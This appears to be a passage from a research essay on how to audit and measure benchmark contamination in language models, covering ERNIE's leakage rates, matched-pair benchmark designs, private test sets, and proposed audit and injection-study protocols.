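Checking the benchmarks that developers have the strongest motive to train on is a sensible way to find contamination, but a bad way to estimate how common it is. Suppose one benchmark in ten is especially tempting, and developers train on 40% of those and 5% of the rest. An auditor who checks only the tempting benchmarks will find a contamination rate of 40%, while the rate for all benchmarks is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%.

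The results for the ERNIE model show how much the choice of benchmark can matter. Its leakage rate was 80.1% on GSM8K and zero on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the MATH test split. Xu and colleagues chose GSM8K and MATH by the same criteria, yet an auditor who used only GSM8K would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who used only MATH. On half of the 20 benchmarks, its rate was 2.7% or less.

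The choice of models also matters. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 47 public models and found that contamination mostly raised their scores by similar amounts, leaving the rankings largely intact. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, however, marking every leaked item wrong lowered ERNIE's average from 85.17 to 68.55 and moved it from first to last among the four models. The findings are compatible if ERNIE is one of the rare exceptions. The adjustment is also harsh, since it reduces ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91.21% to 17.21% when a model this capable could surely have solved many of those problems without having seen them.

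To show that scarcity was the cause, an audit of benchmarks that developers are tempted to train on also needs a comparable benchmark for a skill with plentiful data. Without one, Xu and colleagues could not tell whether developers had used GSM8K and MATH because data was scarce, because everyone reported those scores, or because the files were easy to download.

The new leakage figures give some reason to doubt that scarcity explains much. GPQA and SuperGPQA both test graduate-level knowledge, for which good questions are expensive. ERNIE reproduced more than a third of GPQA but less than 0.1% of SuperGPQA, which is newer and much larger. HumanEval had the highest rate, although short Python exercises are abundant. These figures cover only one model. After answering a question, it sometimes recited the next ones in their original order, which suggests that it had trained on copies of the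 benchmark files, and those may have been collected without any thought of scarcity.

### A matched-pair design

To test whether scarcity leads to more contamination, researchers would need two benchmarks that are as alike as possible except for the supply of outside data. They should match in format, difficulty, age, size and publicity. Developers should also care equally about both scores, which is the hardest condition to meet.

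FLORES is the nearest existing approximation because it has the same sentences in every language. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* uses 997 of them in 15 languages, from English and Spanish to Bambara and Fon. It compares Bloomz, which trained on FLORES, with a similarly sized Llama model that has no reported exposure to FLORES. Bloomz did not train on two of the languages, Ewe and Maori, so the comparison includes unexposed languages as well as an apparently unexposed model.

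But translations of the same sentence tend to leak together, and a model that has seen the English version may translate the sentence from Ewe more accurately. Developers probably care more about their scores in Spanish than in Fon. If FLORES leaked more often in Spanish, scarcity might still have increased the temptation to train on the benchmark in Fon, but not enough to make up for the lower stakes.

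A new pair of benchmarks would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could commission one for a skill with plentiful practice material and one for a skill with little, and release both on the same day with training and test splits. They would keep a private twin of each. A year later, they would check the same set of new models for familiarity with the public and private items. The estimate would be

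effect of scarcity = (public − private, scarce skill) − (public − private, plentiful skill)

Suppose models complete 45% of short passages from the public items and 30% from the private ones for the scarce skill, but 50% and 44% for the plentiful skill. The gaps are 15 and 6 points, and the difference between them, 9 points, is the estimated effect of scarcity. The private twins account for some kinds of text being easier to predict, much as the reworded items did in the audit by Xu and colleagues.

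Researchers should compare familiarity here rather than scores. A leaked item may raise a score more when other data is scarce, so the gap in scores could be larger for the scarce skill even if developers had used both benchmarks equally. Familiarity bears more directly on the researchers' question of whether the items were in the training data, though it wouldn't show whether someone put them there deliberately.

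The argument from scarcity also depends on leaked items helping a model more when other training data is scarce. A laboratory experiment could test this by training four versions of one model, with little or plenty of other data and with or without the leaked items. The researchers would calculate the gain from the leak at each level of data, then subtract the gain with plenty of data from the gain with little.

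*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) describes a controlled experiment that injects 200 items from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, into the training data and holds out another 200. The clean and contaminated runs have the same number of updates and tokens. The paper distinguishes the share of a benchmark that researchers inject from the share of exposed items in the set they test. If they inject 200 items from a benchmark of 1,000, the injected share is 20%. If they then test the model on those 200 and 200 others, the exposed share is 50%. They can change the exposed share without retraining, but this only shows how sensitive their test is. To learn the effect of more contamination, they have to train another model.

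Even carefully matched models differ by chance. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), two of the 8-billion-parameter Hubble models differed by about 2 points on items that neither had seen in training. The paper subtracts this difference from the estimates for items inserted between 1 and 256 times. Without that correction, the chance difference could be mistaken for an effect of contamination, or hide one.

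### Private test sets and trust

A researcher who followed current guidance on benchmark design would avoid benchmarks that make good testbeds for a contamination audit. Bean and colleagues recommend writing new items instead of reusing old ones, checking whether the source material was already in common training data, and keeping some items private. They also recommend justifying the sample size, and found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Xu and colleagues' criteria cover neither sample size nor how well a benchmark measures its target skill. Those omissions are reasonable for an audit, but they make the criteria unsuitable for choosing a measure of ability.

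Developers can't train on an entirely private benchmark unless it leaks, so an auditor has little contamination to look for. Such a benchmark is useful to an auditor as a clean comparison for a public one.

Keeping a benchmark private makes it harder to trust. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, want a benchmark's content to be private and its design public. The content includes the questions, the answer key and the scoring rules. The design covers what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does.

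Their model is the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board keeps upcoming questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The US government's face recognition tests work similarly, and the agency that runs them has no product to sell. Scale AI, by contrast, runs private leaderboards for language models and also sells training data to developers. Truong and colleagues warn that this data may resemble its tests, which would favor its clients.

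The analogy with the SAT is limited because a student can't remember every question, whereas testing a closed model means sending the whole test to its developer's servers. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend replacing private questions regularly. But *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that frequent changes make it harder to compare this year's models with last year's.

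Keeping a test private also makes its mistakes harder for outsiders to find. SWE-bench Verified was public, so outsiders could have found its flawed problems themselves. With a private test, they would have to trust the owner to look for such errors and admit to them. An independent reviewer with access to the questions could find a wrong answer in the key, and so could the public if the owner released old questions after replacing them. Publishing only the test's design would not reveal that kind of error.

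Esposito and Zhang reach a similar conclusion from an economic model. They calculate an item's usefulness by multiplying how close its difficulty is to the ability of current models by 1 − *z*, where *z* is the item's exposure to training or gaming. An item with an exposure of 0.8 keeps only a fifth of its usefulness. Publishing items raises *z*, while publishing the procedures lets outsiders check the work. The model also predicts that private companies will spend too little on good tests because much of the benefit goes to others, so they call for public funding.

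The assumption that hard, expert-written questions are less likely to leak looks doubtful. ERNIE reproduced a third of the questions in GPQA but almost none of those in ARC-Easy, a set of much simpler science questions.

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose a way to publish a test without making it useful for training. When a language model reads a question, it stores intermediate results as numbers, which it uses to write the answer. The benchmark's owner would publish these numbers instead of the question's text. A model could continue from them, but a developer would not have the text needed for ordinary training. Every model stores different numbers, so evaluators would have to translate them from one model to another, and any translation errors would affect the scores. A developer might also be able to recover the text by getting a model that can answer from these numbers to write the question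 out.

Another approach is to accept some contamination and correct for it. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) suggests that developers deliberately add some test items to the training data in known amounts. The model's results on those items would show how much memorization raises its score, and evaluators could use that to adjust its score on the rest. This sacrifices part of the test and relies on the developer's cooperation, so it would suit open projects such as Olmo better than a company that wants to hide contamination.

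### An audit in late 2026

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the developers of new open base models have trained on test items.

1. Choose GPQA as the main testbed. It is well known, and independent questions of the same quality are expensive. GSM8K would be a weaker choice now that leading developers have largely moved on from it.
2. Add MMLU, which is also multiple-choice and widely used but covers subjects with plentiful practice material. Add SuperGPQA as well, to see what happens when the skill is similar but the benchmark is newer. These aren't perfect matches, since MMLU is older and easier than GPQA.
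3. Fix the list of models and benchmarks before running any tests, and publish every result, including the zeros.
4. Use the continuation test, with strict matching of questions and answers. Check a sample of matches by hand, because common phrases and questions built from templates can match by coincidence.
5. Commission a private twin of GPQA if the budget allows. With 448 questions, the standard error is about 2.2 points at 66% accuracy, so only a fairly large gap between the original and the twin would mean much.
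6. Report the share of items each model reproduced as a minimum for that model and benchmark. Don't present it as the rate for the whole industry, and ask the developers how the items got in before calling it misuse.

If GPQA leaked more than MMLU across many developers, that would partly support the argument from scarcity. The matched pair of new benchmarks would be a better test but would take at least a year.

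### An injection study in late 2026

Now suppose a researcher wants to know whether leaked items are worth more when other data is scarce.

1. Generate a new set of fictional events with the FictionalQA method. The original has been public since 2025, so recent models may have trained on it. With new events, it doesn't matter which real benchmarks the starting model has seen.
2. Set the supply of other data directly, by giving the model either one document about each event or all 15.
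3. At each level, train one version with leaked questions and answers for half of the events and one version without any. Keep the total number of tokens the same by filling the gaps with web text. Also fix how many times each document appears. Kirchenbauer and colleagues kept fiction at 5% of the mixture, so their smaller sets repeated more often, which would confuse the supply of data with repetition.
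4. Write wrong answers of the same type as the right one, such as four people's names. Test each version on both halves of the events, so that learning about the format shows up as a gain on the half that didn't leak.
5. Make the test large enough. The result depends on four scores, so a 95% margin of 2 points at 66% accuracy takes about 8,600 independent questions in each half. FictionalQA yielded about 30 usable questions per event, which implies roughly 280 events for each half. Comparing the models question by question would reduce that number, but several questions about one event aren't fully independent, which would raise it again.
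6. Repeat the leak with a real skill, because remembering invented facts is not the same as reasoning. MuSR is a reasonable choice with Olmo 3. Add a control benchmark on which the model already scores well above chance, as Spiesberger and colleagues recommend.
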